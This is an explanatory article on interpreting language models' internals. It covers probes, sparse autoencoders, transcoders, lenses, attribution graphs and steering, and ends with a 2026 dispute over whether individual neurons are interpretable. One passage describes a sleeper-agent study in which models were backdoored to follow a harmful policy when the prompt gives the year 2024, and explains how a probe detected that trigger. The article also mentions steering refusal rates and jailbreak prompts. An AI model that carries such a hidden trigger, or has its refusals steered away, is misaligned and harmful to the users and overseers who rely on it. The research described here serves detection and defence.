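# Interpreting deployed large language models as their architectures change

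## What does it mean to look inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each entry in a fixed vocabulary comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by repeating this step, often hundreds of times per reply. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how the model gets from the text to the probabilities. Whoever runs the model can record every number it computes, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean. Developers design the training procedure, which sets billions of parameters but produces no explanation of what they do.

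Researchers have been trying to close that gap for decades. Hinton argued in 1986 that networks spread a concept over many units, and between 2016 and 2019 researchers catalogued many linguistic properties that they could read out of a model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer for each token. The term "mechanistic interpretability" later came to mean work that links such internal quantities to behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define it as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to what the model does. Behavioural testing, by contrast, compares inputs with outputs without looking inside the model.

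Looking inside a language model can mean three things. A researcher may detect that a property is present, for example by finding that the activations differ systematically when the prompt is in French. She may decompose the activations into parts that each have a meaning, without deciding beforehand which parts to look for. Or she may explain the mechanism, the steps by which the model gets from the prompt to the answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between searching for concepts chosen in advance and reverse engineering, which breaks a network into components, forms hypotheses about what each one does and then tests them. It is easy to mistake detection for explanation, so it helps to ask which of the two each tool below provides.

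### One token through a transformer

Researchers developed most of these tools for the transformer, the dominant design for language models since its publication in 2017. A common example in the field is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a competent model continues with "Austin".

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's row in an embedding table. The row is a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is several thousand in a large model. In the classic design, the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum, $x_0$, is the start of that token's residual stream, the running vector to which every later layer adds its output. We follow the stream of the last token, "is", because the model computes the next word from it.

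Each layer begins with attention, which moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to obtain a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. At position $t$ it compares the query with the keys of all positions up to $t$, and a softmax (a function that turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one) converts the comparison into attention weights:

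$$a_{t,s} = \text{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \text{head}_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, v_s$$

If a head's attention weight from "is" to "Dallas" is 0.9, the head adds to the stream at "is" mostly what its value matrix extracts from "Dallas". *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes two separable jobs within a head. The query and key matrices score pairs of tokens, and the value and output matrices determine what the head writes. A layer runs many heads in parallel and sums their outputs.

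Next comes the feed-forward layer, also known as a multi-layer perceptron or MLP. It treats every position separately. It expands the vector into a wider set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ (in the original design ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero) and projects the result back to $d$ numbers:

$$\text{FF}(x) = W_2\, \sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

Researchers often find factual recall in these layers, so the step from Dallas to Texas would be a natural one for them to carry out. The whole layer then amounts to two additions:

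$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \text{Attn}(x_l) + \text{FF}\big(x_l + \text{Attn}(x_l)\big)$$

The feed-forward layer therefore works on a stream that already includes attention's output. After the last layer $L$, the model multiplies the vector at "is" by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives one score, or logit, for every vocabulary entry. A final softmax turns these scores into probabilities: $p = \text{softmax}(W_U x_L)$. The software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

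Interpretability research relies heavily on the additions in the equations above. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) proposed treating the residual stream as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. When the recursion is unrolled, the final vector equals the embedding plus the sum of what all the heads and feed-forward layers have written. A head in layer 3 can therefore influence layer 30 directly, and a researcher can ask how much each component contributed to the logit for "Austin". The equations leave out normalisation, which rescales the vector before each component works on it. For a fixed input this is close to multiplying by a constant, so the literature usually drops it from the notation. But the constant changes with the input, and some of the tools have to account for that explicitly.

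### Features and superposition

The additive picture divides a model into layers, attention heads and neurons, but these are poor units of meaning. Most neurons in language models respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human, which makes them hard to label. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem for attention heads and consider whole layers too coarse.

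Researchers therefore study features instead. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the model represents internally, often as a direction in activation space. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the behaviour associated with its concept. If features are directions $f_i$, an activation is roughly a weighted sum of them, $x \approx \sum_i \alpha_i f_i$, and the dot product $f_i \cdot x$ estimates how strongly feature $i$ is present. The architecture does not single out individual coordinates in the residual stream, so there is no particular reason for a feature to line up with one of them.

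The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. For example, two neurons can store three features as the unit vectors $A = (1, 0)$, $B = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $C = (-0.5, -0.87)$, which are 120 degrees apart. The first neuron responds to all three features, so its value alone is weak evidence of which ones are active. When only $A$ is active, the dot products with $A$, $B$ and $C$ are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a rule that ignores negative values correctly identifies $A$. When $A$ and $B$ are both active, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which still identifies the right pair but at half strength. When all three are active, the vectors cancel out. Superposition is therefore useful when few features are active at a time. It is far more useful in thousands of dimensions,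 where a very large number of directions can be almost at right angles and barely interfere with each other. How well the hypothesis describes large models is still disputed.

### Detecting a property

The simplest instrument is the linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations with known labels:

$$\hat{y} = g(W x_l + b)$$

Here $x_l$ is the activation at layer $l$, $W$ and $b$ are learned, and $g$ turns the score into a prediction. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates the idea with a three-neuron model whose average activation over many prompts about cats is (0.8, 0, 0.35). That vector is a candidate "cat direction". Its dot product with a new activation of (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) is about 0.67, but with (0.1, 0.9, 0) it is only 0.08, so a threshold between the two values would flag only the first activation.

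Probes can work well despite this simplicity. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models with a deliberately implanted backdoor. These models behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and followed a harmful policy when it gave 2024. To build a detector, the experimenters took prompts that asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted the mean activation for "no" from the mean for "yes". They used no examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. When they projected activations onto the resulting direction, a randomly chosen input with the trigger scored higher than a randomly chosen input without it more than 99 percent of the time (an AUROC above 99 percent). MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this success to the large distance between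 the activations for the two kinds of input, which made them separable along many directions. Behaviour that arises in ordinary training may not be as easy to separate.

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it, since later layers may not use what the probe detects. A sufficiently complex probe can even fit labels unrelated to the model's representation. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and report selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one. A failed probe is only weak evidence that a property is absent, because the property may be present in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect.

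Probes need labels. A lens needs none, because it translates an intermediate activation into the output words it favours. The original version, the logit lens of 2020, applies the model's own unembedding matrix early:

$$\text{logits}_l = W_U x_l$$

In an illustration from Barez and colleagues, a twelve-layer model processes the sequence A B C A B, and the token C enters the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and rises to first place by the last layer. The method relies on the layer-6 vector already being in the format that the output step expects, and often it is not. The tuned lens corrects for this with a learned matrix and offset per layer, $W_U(W_l x_l + b_l)$, fitted so that the result comes close to the model's final prediction. This makes it good at forecasting the output but less informative about intermediate steps. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues published in 2026,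 replaces the fitted matrix with $J_l$, the average effect that a small change in the layer-$l$ activation has on the final-layer vectors at the same and later positions. It then decodes $J_l x_l$ (after normalisation) through $W_U$. The resulting words are those the activation tends to promote at some later point in the text, including concepts the model needs to reach an answer but may never output.

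### Decomposing activations

A probe finds only what somebody thought of looking for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get the list of features from the model itself. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. It has an encoder, which computes the feature strengths $z$, and a decoder, whose columns are the feature directions:

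$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}} x + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{out}} z + b_{\text{out}}$$

Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature strengths and pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The penalty uses a sum because a count of the active features, though more direct, gives no gradient to train on. Researchers also fix the length of the decoder columns. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking $z$ and enlarging the columns to match, without becoming any sparser.

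An SAE for the toy model above can use the three directions $A$, $B$ and $C$ as both its encoder rows and its decoder columns, with ReLU in between and no offsets. An activation of (1, 0) gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, ReLU turns these into $z = (1, 0, 0)$, and the decoder returns (1, 0) exactly. The SAE thus separates three features that were mixed across two neurons. When $A$ and $B$ are active together, it activates the right two features, but its output is half the proper length, which gives a reconstruction error of 0.25.

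Real dictionaries are far larger. With 4,000 dimensions and an expansion factor of 8, an SAE has 32,000 entries. A common variant keeps only the $k$ most active entries for each token, with $k$ typically between 32 and 150. The entries have no names, so researchers or another language model read the passages that activate an entry most and write a label for what they have in common. These labels can be wrong.

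An SAE describes a state of the model. To describe a step, researchers use a transcoder, a sparse substitute for a feed-forward layer. It has the same form and nearly the same loss, but it takes the layer's input and has to produce the layer's output:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{FF}(x) - (W_{\text{out}} z + b_{\text{out}}) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1, \qquad z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}} x + b_{\text{in}})$$

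In the Dallas prompt, for example, one transcoder feature might become active when the stream contains "Dallas" and write a direction that represents "Texas". An SAE on the layer's output could detect "Texas", while the transcoder also links it to the input that produced it. A cross-layer transcoder extends this by letting a feature computed at one layer contribute to the reconstructed outputs of that layer and all later feed-forward layers.

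### Explaining how an answer comes about

Even a perfect inventory of features would leave open which of them the model uses. Settling that takes intervention, and the simplest intervention is steering, in which researchers add a vector to the activations while the model runs. They usually build the vector as a difference of means:

$$v = \text{mean}(x_l \mid \text{behaviour present}) - \text{mean}(x_l \mid \text{behaviour absent}), \qquad \tilde{x}_l = x_l + \alpha v$$

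The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets the direction. Arditi and colleagues (2024) computed such a vector from prompts that a model refuses and prompts that it answers, trying different layers and token positions to find the most effective one. Interventions along this vector strongly changed how often the model refused. As in the sleeper-agent detector, a dot product with the vector measures a property, and adding the vector changes that property. Steering is therefore a useful check on a probe, but it shows only that the vector influences the model's behavior. The vector may move several features at once, and other directions may also matter for refusal.

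Activation patching locates the influence more precisely. The researcher runs the model on two prompts and copies selected activations from one run into the other. For a set of components $S$, the effect is

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}]})\big)$$

where $f$ is the model, $\tilde{h}$ holds the activations from the other run and $M$ is a score computed from the output. In the example, the second prompt could name Oakland instead of Dallas, and $M$ could be the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento". Suppose $M$ is 4 in the normal run and falls to −1 once the layer-10 activation at "Dallas" comes from the Oakland run. The effect is 5, and the identity of the state evidently passes through that place. If the same swap at layer 25 changes nothing, later positions must already have picked up the information by then. By repeating the procedure for many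 components, or for single connections between them, researchers arrive at a circuit, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines as a sparse subgraph of the model's computation that is responsible for a given behaviour.

The best-known circuit continues repeated sequences, for example by predicting C after A B C A B. Elhage and colleagues found it in a small model with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C holds information about the B before it. At the final B, the query of a second-layer head, called the induction head, matches that information, so the head attends to C and raises the logit for C. A lens shows the prediction of C getting stronger through the layers. The circuit explains why, and experimenters can test the explanation by disabling the first head and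 checking that the induction head no longer raises the logit for C.

Finding that circuit took patient manual work on a very small model. Attribution graphs are an attempt to get comparable explanations for larger ones, one prompt at a time. Ameisen and colleagues introduced them in 2025 in *Circuit Tracing*, with an 18-layer model as the test case. They put a cross-layer transcoder in place of the feed-forward layers, so that the units of the computation become features instead of neurons. For the prompt in question they then hold the attention weights and the normalisation constants at the values from the original run, and add an error term at each layer for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. What remains between features is linear, and the influence of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ has a simple form:

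$$A_{s \to t} = z_s \; r_t^{\top} J\, w_s$$

Here $z_s$ is the activation of the source feature, $w_s$ is the vector it writes, $r_t$ is the vector with which the target reads, and $J$ is the path between them through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. If a "Texas" feature has activation 2 and its output, carried along that path, overlaps by 0.3 with what an "Austin" feature reads, the edge has weight 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. A feature that writes to several layers contributes one such term for each layer. The package *circuit-tracer* computes the weights of edges from all active features, error terms and input tokens to other features and the output logits. Users can also change a feature's value and check whether the output changes as expected from the graph.

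The graphs are still partial. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says they "(partially) reveal the steps" behind an output. Because attention is held fixed, a graph shows what flowed along the attention weights but not why the weights had those values. Someone also has to interpret the graphs. The post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* cites an estimate that an experienced analyst needs about two hours to work through a single prompt, whereas a trained probe requires one dot product per token.

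Whether the extra depth is worth the effort depends on the purpose. A filter that flags suspicious requests can work without a theory of how the model came to the property it detects. Barez and colleagues see a need for mechanistic analysis when developers want to show that a capability is absent, which behavioural tests cannot do, or to give guarantees for inputs unlike any they have tried.

### What the tools take for granted

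All of these formulas describe the standard transformer, and they depend on its design to different degrees. A lens works only if intermediate vectors occupy the same space as the final one, as they do in a single residual stream. An attribution graph needs attention weights that can be read and held fixed. A probe fitted on one set of prompts can be carried over to another only if "the activation at layer 20" refers to the same stage of the computation on every input. Several tools also require the model to produce text from left to right, one token at a time, so that each position depends only on what came before it and there is a definite next token to explain.

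| Tool | One residual stream | Readable attention weights | Fixed sequence of layers | Text produced left to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Any vector from a fixed place will do | No | Yes, same layer in training and use | Partly: the token it reads must come after the relevant text |
| SAE | Any vector from a fixed place will do | No | Yes, one dictionary per place | No |
| Transcoder | Needs a feed-forward layer with a clear input and output | No | Yes, one transcoder per layer | No |
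| Lens | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, it decodes upcoming tokens |
| Activation patching | Any place that matches in both runs will do | No | Yes, same place in both runs | Partly: changes reach only later tokens |
| Attribution graph | Yes | Yes, held fixed | Yes, the whole path | Yes, it explains one next token |
| Steering vector | Yes, later layers must receive what it adds | No | Yes, same layer in training and use | Partly: users often add it again at each new token |

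## Why does understanding of the largest models stay incomplete?

Nobody has yet fully explained how a large language model works, and unusual designs are only part of the reason. Even on a standard transformer, which meets every assumption in the table above, the tools still miss much of what the model computes. For several years most researchers attributed this to superposition and trained sparse dictionaries to undo it, but the dictionaries had problems of their own. In 2025 Google DeepMind adopted less ambitious goals, and in October 2026 a well-known researcher argued that the field should go back to reading neurons directly.

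### What the dictionaries leave out

In May and June 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI published SAEs for models that their customers were using at the time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On an average token fewer than 300 features were active, and together they explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations:

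$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation, so a dictionary that always returned the mean would score zero. Up to 35 percent of the variation was therefore left in the error, which nobody had labeled. The largest dictionary was also smaller than it looked, because about 65 percent of its features never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features in it for only about 60 percent of them.

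Variance is an imperfect measure because a small part of an activation can strongly affect the answer. A more informative test replaces $x$ with the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ inside the model and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, with a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. The altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

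Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting any of the best SAEs of that time usually reduced a model's performance to that of a model trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. He thought few people outside the field knew this, partly because most SAE papers report the damage on a linear scale. Loss, the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the correct next token, falls ever more slowly as compute grows, so the same increase in loss undoes a larger factor of compute in a better model. For example, if loss were proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is compute, a rise from 4.5 to 5.0 would undo about an eightfold increase in compute, since $(5.0/4.5)^{20} \approx 8$. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 would undo more than a three-hundredfold increase.

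Another common score, "loss recovered", compares the SAE with a much cruder change, setting the whole activation to zero. If the loss is 2.0 in the intact model, 2.4 with the SAE and 10 with zeros, the SAE recovers 95 percent. Yet on the curve above, the same rise of 0.4 would undo nearly a fortyfold increase in compute. Leo Gao, first author on the GPT-4 work, agreed in a reply to Bushnaq that the score gives misleadingly big numbers. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, also agreed, but pointed out that the right scaling curve for a given model is hard to find, so any conversion into compute is rough.

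These figures are all from 2024, and each concerns one SAE at one layer. Tracing a circuit requires dictionaries at many layers, and their errors can add up. The error terms in attribution graphs keep the arithmetic exact but leave part of the path unexplained. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball recalls a warning by Anthropic's Chris Olah that a large part of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

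### Features that change with the dictionary

The part that an SAE does rebuild depends on how researchers trained it. A larger dictionary often replaces a broad feature, such as one for dogs, with several narrower ones for breeds, which researchers call feature splitting. Both lists of features may be accurate, but the number of features listed for a model depends on the dictionary size the researchers chose.

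Absorption is more troublesome and results directly from the sparsity penalty. Suppose a model represents "this word starts with S" as a direction $s$ and the word "short" as a direction $w$, both of length one and at right angles. On the token "short" the activation is $x = s + w$. A dictionary with one entry for each direction needs both at strength 1, so the penalty is 2. If the dictionary instead stores the combined direction $(s + w)/\sqrt{2}$ as its entry for "short", that entry alone rebuilds $x$ exactly at strength $\sqrt{2}$, and the penalty falls to about 1.41. Training therefore favours the combined entry, and the "starts with S" feature does not activate on "short", though it still activates on other words that start with S. Someone who reads the feature's label would not expect this exception. A feature for deception could likewise fail to activate on one kind of deception if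 that kind had its own entry.

The features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds also depend on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on one feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30 percent of those features. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts the disappointment that followed such findings in 2024 and 2025. Different teams mapped the same model and got different results, and a feature labeled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no visible connection to religion.

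How much this instability matters depends on the claim. A researcher who wants one feature that controls refusals can test it by steering, and it makes little difference that another run would have produced a slightly different one. But instability makes it nearly impossible to show that a model has no representation of a dangerous skill, because the next dictionary may contain the feature that this one lacked.

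### Checking an explanation without an answer key

These problems would be easier to fix if researchers could compare a dictionary with the correct list of features, but no such list exists for a trained language model. Researchers can build toy models with features they planted themselves and count how many a dictionary finds or misses, but nobody knows how closely these toy models resemble a large model. For real models, they rely on indirect scores such as reconstruction error, sparsity and how sensible the labels look. Those scores can mislead, because an SAE can extract features that look meaningful even from a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing.

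Interventions give a better check. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use two standard scores for a proposed circuit $C$. Let $m$ be the model's preference for the right answer, for example the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" after "The parents". The experimenters replace the activations of everything outside the circuit with their averages over a dataset and measure $m(C)$. Then they do the reverse, averaging out the circuit and keeping the rest, $\bar{C}$. With $M$ for the intact model and $\varnothing$ for a model in which they have averaged out everything, the scores are

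$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Despite its name, completeness should be low. If the preference is 5 in the intact model, 0 with everything averaged out, 4.5 with the circuit alone and 0.5 without it, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. Scores close to these are good evidence that the circuit carries the behaviour on this kind of sentence. The researcher may still have described the parts incorrectly, since neither score depends on the descriptions, and different parts may produce the behaviour in other sentences.

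### One prompt at a time

Attribution graphs face both difficulties. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used them to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, plans rhymes, adds numbers and works out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas. They reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then a graph captured only a small part of the mechanism. The published examples are therefore successes rather than typical results.

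The quarter is also a fraction of individual prompts. Both the parts of a circuit and the connections between them may change with the input, so someone has to check whether the model gets from "Oakland" to "Sacramento" by the same route as from "Dallas" to "Austin". A general claim about how the model recalls capitals would need many graphs and a way to merge them.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looks for small groups of neurons that do the same job on many prompts. It reports thousands of such groups in Llama-3.1-8B, for jobs such as grammatical agreement, fixed phrases, copying and arithmetic. To qualify, a group must be both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour within at least one layer. Groups of at most 128 neurons qualified on 10.3 percent of held-out prompts. This is progress in finding groups that the model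 reuses across prompts, since nobody had to name the behaviours beforehand. On the other nine tenths of the prompts, the method found no small group that qualified, either because the computation is more spread out or because the search missed it.

### Should researchers still aim for full understanding?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in SAEs before it tested whether they helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The test included prompts unlike those in the training set, such as jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) reported that linear probes on the raw activations did very well. Probes restricted to a few SAE features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar prompts, where the team had hoped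 that cleaner concepts would help. The team gave SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as one tool among others.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues gave up near-complete reverse engineering as their main goal. They proposed starting with a concrete safety problem, choosing a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest method first. More than one experiment supports this change. Arora and colleagues also note that supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples, often outperform sparse dictionaries.

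Supporters of the pragmatic approach acknowledge that a stand-in task measures progress only on problems somebody has already thought of. A probe for harmful intent doesn't help if the danger is something nobody has collected examples of. Leo Gao replied the same month with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, arguing that researchers were still making steady progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits and should not abandon the larger goal. Barez and colleagues treat the two programmes as separate research orientations with different trade-offs, and the whole field need not choose one. A developer's choice between them depends, as with probes and circuits, on whether the developer wants a filter or a guarantee.

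### The dispute over neurons

Both camps had mostly accepted, on evidence that looked strong, that individual neurons mixed too many concepts to study directly. In Anthropic's 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity*, a human rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron scored zero. The same year, a project that Nick Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

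On 15 October 2026 Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, said that the field had misread this evidence. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he presents as an informal essay and a working hypothesis, begins with image models. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in a 2014 network named InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron also fires for pool tables but not for the face of a dobermann, which is consistent with the V shape. According to the news aggregator Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision of 30 October makes the claim slightly more cautious, saying that the neuron does detect cats and cars and that the V shape is what they have in common.

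Researchers disagree about how networks learn. If superposition is right, a network with too few neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated things because they rarely occur together. Cammarata instead proposes recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and extends to related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the original letter sequence. Under superposition, smaller networks should have neurons that respond to stranger mixtures of things. Cammarata trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones had coarser neurons instead, such as a single car neuron where a larger network has several for different kinds of car. With a better architecture but the same size and training data, he found 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in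 the last layer easy to interpret, where he had once found almost none.

For language models the evidence is thinner. Most current models use a gated feed-forward layer, in which a neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream:

$$h_i = \text{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The neuron adds $h_i w_i$ to the stream, where $w_i$ is a fixed output vector. Because $u_i \cdot x$ can be negative, the neuron can add its vector or subtract it. Cammarata calls these two cases "poles" and interprets them separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, he estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job and another 7 percent have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent.

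He warns against relying on the exact numbers, because they depend on how many weak activations the auditor considers. For example, one neuron's strong activations are about the *Titanic*, while its weaker ones also cover steam engines and sea voyages in general. The numbers also depend on what counts as one job. Two similar idioms in different languages could be one job or two.

Nanda's objection starts from this point. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. Other reactions were much more positive. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon suggested that people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history.

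The worry about loose definitions is serious because people are good at finding a common thread after the fact. Ball's piece unintentionally demonstrates this. He invents a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, then explains that Italy manufactures all of them. Almost any short list has an explanation like this, so a label is convincing only if it predicts cases that whoever wrote it has not seen. Cammarata does have examples of such labels. The blog thezvi quotes his account of a neuron that fired on "pr", on encoded web addresses and on some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too. But one well-chosen neuron is not enough evidence to settle a claim about 90 percent of neurons.

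The 1.7 percent figure describes GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, and comes from an automated method that only looked for simple explanations. Some readers compared it with the 90 percent figure and wrongly concluded that interpretability had jumped that much in three years. For the closest thing to a fair comparison, Cammarata reexamined GPT-2 XL with current AI tools. Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons. The margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so the improvement on the same model is large. Some of it comes from better tools and some from a more generous standard, and the published figures do not separate the two.

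### From labels to predictions

The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026), came out on 10 November. The team tested whether a model relies on the weak activations that are hard to label. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks. When they set the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons to zero on each forward pass, the loss rose by 2.9 percent. On the illustrative curve from earlier, that would undo the gain from less than a twofold increase in compute. The comparison with SAEs is loose because the models and interventions differ, but it is encouraging for neurons.

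Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and write short descriptions of them. A second model, which saw only the description, predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The comparison passages were random text, though, and a passage about Colorado is fairly easy to tell from a random one. A harder test replaced the neuron's strong activations with values simulated from the description. The simulated values repaired 73 percent of the damage caused by switching off the neuron, counting only the damage that this kind of replacement could repair. The descriptions therefore capture much of what the model needs from the neuron, but they miss more than a quarter of it even for strong activations, where they work best. Tigges and colleagues also state that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

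The sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test measures how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, which supports the idea that larger models are tidier. But larger models also have many more neurons, so the number needed per token rises about twentyfold across the same family. Someone trying to examine every neuron that matters for one token would therefore have far more to examine in the larger model.

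In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone, a participant in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic avoid part of the argument about definitions by looking at what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what makes it fire. They describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic by its inputs, but its output in both cases is the name "John". In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This is the most favourable evidence for neurons in the dispute, but it concerns single contributions, so a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions.

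### Circuits made of neurons

Before the essay appeared, Arora and colleagues had asked whether a circuit made of neurons needs more parts than one made of SAE features, rather than whether a neuron has one meaning. Smaller circuits were the practical reason for preferring SAEs. Their main test used Llama 3.1 8B and sentence openings such as "The athletes that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athletes", not "managers". They selected the circuits on 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs.

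Earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage, partly because researchers often used the feed-forward layer's output, after projection back into the residual stream, as the neuron baseline. Neurons inside the layer each pass through their own nonlinearity, unlike coordinates of the residual stream, and this can favor aligning meaningful quantities with individual neurons during training. Circuits measured on these inner neurons were about 100 times smaller.

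The other change concerned how to decide which neurons matter. The usual method, integrated gradients, estimates a neuron's influence at several steps between the singular and the plural sentence and averages the results. In deep models these estimates are noisy. Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which holds the attention weights, the normalisation and part of each nonlinearity at their values for the input in question, much as an attribution graph does. A neuron's score is then a simple product:

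$$\text{score} = \big(h(x) - h(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial h}$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the two versions of the sentence, and the derivative comes from the simplified model. If a neuron's activation is 3 for the plural and 1 for the singular, and the derivative is 0.2, its score is 0.4. One backward pass gives the scores of all neurons, compared with ten in their version of integrated gradients. With these scores, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, roughly as few as the number of SAE features needed. Arora and colleagues ran the final tests on the original model, so there was no reconstruction error either.

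They also repeated the Dallas example. Small sets of neurons encoded steps such as the one from a city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the answer. This weakens the case for training a dictionary first. It has little bearing on Cammarata's 90 percent, because a circuit can be small even if each of its neurons serves other functions in other sentences. Subject-verb agreement is also among the simplest things a language model does.

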